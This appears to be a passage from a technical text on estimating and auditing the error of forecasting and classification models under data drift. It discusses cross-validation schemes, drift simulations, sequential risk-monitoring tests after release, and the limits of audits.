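A scheme that estimates errors well may still choose models badly. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested this on 3,111 real series, mostly daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. For each series, they had ten schemes choose among 50 models using the first 70% of the data, then compared each choice with the model that performed best on the last 30%.

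The next table shows five of the schemes. The loss is the median percentage by which the chosen model's error exceeded the best model's.

| Scheme | Chose the best model | Loss, all series | Loss, under 1,000 observations | Loss, longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining, growing window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
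| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

No scheme was good at finding the best of the 50 models, compared with the 2% success rate of random choice. The typical loss was still small, presumably because many candidates performed almost equally well, but every scheme had large losses on some series.

The single holdout estimated errors well on non-stationary series but was the worst scheme for choosing a model. A single test period can favour one model by luck, and averaging over several periods reduces this effect. Shuffled validation was only slightly worse than the best schemes at choosing a model. If shuffling lowers every model's error estimate by a similar amount, the models' ranking stays the same.

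That result may not hold for models with richer inputs. All 50 candidates used only recent values of the series, so none could identify the period from a date or a software version. As the random-walk example showed, shuffled cross-validation is a poor way to choose between candidates when only some of them can use such information.

The study also tested the common advice to drop early folds with little training data. Discarding the first 40% of the forward-chaining folds left the loss at 1.39% on short series and increased it from 0.24% to 0.30% on longer ones. Early folds can be useful for comparing models even if they bias the error estimate. Discarding them helped on short series only when the researchers averaged each model's rank across folds instead of its error, in which case the loss fell from 1.44% to 1.30%.

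### A 2026 audit with new series

Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, audited seven schemes for evaluating neural networks that learn from many series at once. They used ten network designs and 11 data sets with 5,776 series in total. In the time-only scheme, each network was tested on the end of the same series it had trained on. The other six schemes also used later values for testing, but from series left out of training. None of the seven shuffled time, so the study doesn't change the case against shuffling.

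In the main experiment, 30% of the series appeared only in the hidden period, as new products or shops might. In a second experiment, the training data included every series. Errors are relative to those of a simple seasonal forecast. The ranges cover the six schemes that split by series.

| Measure | New series: time only | New series: split by series | No new series: time only | No new series: split by series |
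|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute estimation error | 0.109 | 0.120–0.141 | 0.092 | 0.105–14.3 |
| Share of estimates that were optimistic | 32% | 26–37% | 31% | 24–42% |
| Chose the best of ten models | 27% | 15–36% | 33% | 27–46% |
| Regret | 0.034 | 0.016–0.044 | 0.012 | 0.019–0.025 |

The time-only scheme gave the most accurate estimates both times, but when new series appeared, five of the six other schemes had lower regret than it did. This again supports treating estimating error and choosing a model as separate tasks, and it suggests that a test should include new units if deployment will. The 14.3 figure comes from a single bootstrap scheme, whose median would probably have looked ordinary.

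Most of the benefit of splitting by series comes from one weather data set with only 21 series. On new series, models chosen by the time-only scheme had an average error of 0.883, compared with 0.858 for models chosen by a single split by series. Without the weather data set, the averages are 0.859 and 0.852.

### Streams with known or rearranged drift

Real records contain few audit dates, so researchers also use simulated streams, where they can measure the deployed error as precisely as they like. Hornung and colleagues, for instance, computed each true error from 200,000 fresh cases. Researchers can also repeat a simulation hundreds of times and vary the speed of drift to see when a scheme fails.

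The weakness of simulated tests is that researchers have to choose the drift. Hornung and colleagues note that no overview based on real data exists of how drift usually looks in applications. A scheme may pass every simulated test because the simulations share an assumption that fails in deployment, such as steady change in one direction.

In 2014, Žliobaitė proposed controlled permutations, which rearrange a real stream. As Hornung and colleagues describe the method, one version cuts the stream into blocks of random length and reorders them, which creates abrupt changes. Another moves randomly chosen cases to the end while keeping their order, so the stream runs through its history twice and old concepts recur. A third creates gradual changes. Žliobaitė argues that a prequential score reflects only the one sequence of changes that occurred. If a scheme or model wins under the original order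 but loses under most rearrangements, its win probably depended on that sequence.

Hornung and colleagues object that it is hard to tell whether the rearranged drift is realistic in strength or form, a problem that the original order doesn't have. Permutation also can't produce a case unlike any in the record, and it can break links between cases, for example by placing a customer's complaint before the purchase.

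A third approach adds artificial drift to real cases. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real streams to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point. Each change dropped cases of one class, relabelled a class, swapped the input columns, or dropped cases with high values of one input. They repeated each setting 50 times to compare 14 drift detectors. The same streams could also be used to audit error estimates.

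A detector's rank can depend heavily on the chosen drift. One detector that monitors only the inputs had an average rank of 1.0 when the input columns changed abruptly and 13.1 when a class was relabelled. The initial shuffle removes seasonal patterns and streaks, so on the Electricity data it would break up the runs of equal labels that let the repeat-last-label rule be right 85% of the time. The framework also assumes that labels arrive immediately, so it can't reveal problems caused by label delay.

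Shuffling the whole record, including the hidden period, is a useful control. Shuffling removes drift, so any large bias that remains must come from something else, such as a smaller training set in the folds or a mistake in the code.

### Checking the estimate after release

The first period in service is one more audit date, and the only one whose data could not have influenced any design choice. To use it, the operator needs labels for a random sample of live cases, drawn regardless of what the model predicted. If the estimated error rate is 10%, about 860 labelled cases are enough to measure the real rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. If riskier cases are more likely to be sampled, the operator has to weight the cases as described earlier for delayed and missing labels.

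An operator who checks every day needs a sequential test instead. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built one from the confidence sequences introduced earlier. It compares the average risk since release with the risk on the original distribution, plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for increases too small to matter:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the original risk from a labelled holdout sample.
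2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average risk since release.
3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the bounds fail with probabilities $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$, however often the operator checks. This guarantee requires a bounded loss. It holds even if the live distribution keeps drifting, provided the test uses a suitable confidence sequence and the cases are independent. Labels can arrive late or in batches. The test isn't designed to flag drift that leaves the loss unchanged, so it avoids the unnecessary retraining that a test for any change in the inputs would cause.

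The operator can replace $U+\varepsilon$ with a fixed limit. Suppose the estimated error is 10% and the limit is 12%. If the real error rate is 17% from the first day, a simple confidence sequence would raise an alarm after roughly 900 labelled cases.

The same test is much slower if the model does well at first. After 10,000 labelled cases at 10% error, a jump to 17% takes another 4,000 cases to lift the true average to 12%, and the test would need about 8,000 to raise an alarm. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of them does. If cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution, false alarms are then guaranteed to be at least $1/\delta$ cases apart on average. With $\delta=0.05$ that is only 20 cases, so the operator needs a far smaller value. Setting $\delta$ to 0.00001 raises the guaranteed average to 100,000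 cases, and the jump would take roughly 2,700 labelled cases to detect.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when loss increases more. A shortage of labels is often the main constraint. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference, which supplements a few true labels with predicted ones, to test average risk while controlling false alarms.

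An alarm doesn't prove that anything changed after release. If shuffled validation produced an estimate that was too low, the live error will exceed it from the start. The bound $U$ doesn't protect against this, because it covers sampling noise in the holdout data but not the bias of the scheme. A fixed limit based on how much error the business can tolerate is easier to interpret. The operator can then compare the live error in the first few weeks with the estimate to see whether the scheme or later drift was at fault.

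### What an audit can't settle

Most operators have only a handful of separate audit periods. A scheme that was equally likely to overestimate or underestimate deployed error would err in the same direction on four out of four independent dates 12.5% of the time, and on six out of six 3% of the time. An operator therefore needs at least six dates to establish even the direction of the bias by this simple test. Adding more models or cases doesn't help much, because they all cover the same periods.

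An audit also relies on future drift resembling past drift. In the drifting-mean example, if the average label stops rising after period 100, the all-history model's deployed error is 1.98. The uncorrected last-block estimate of 2.00 is then nearly perfect, but the correction learnt from earlier dates makes it worse by raising it to 2.20. On the Portuguese tweets, where the topics changed radically, Alpha on the hidden tweets fell from 0.428 at one date to 0.183 at the next, a drop that no arrangement of the earlier tweets into folds could have predicted.

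The hardest case is a model whose use changes the data. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts a month and a new model would catch 80 of them. An audit on past data correctly gives a recall of 80%. After release, half of the fraudsters it catches give up, so the next month there are 60 attempts and the model catches 40. Recall has fallen to 67%, although the model still misses 20 frauds. The audit could not have shown this because the past fraudsters were responding to a different system.

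An operator can measure part of the effect by releasing the new model gradually. If a random tenth of customers get the new model and the rest keep the old one, the two groups face the same outside conditions, so differences in their outcomes reflect the models. But fraudsters may react differently to a model that covers a tenth of customers than to one that covers everyone, so the operator has to keep measuring as the share grows.
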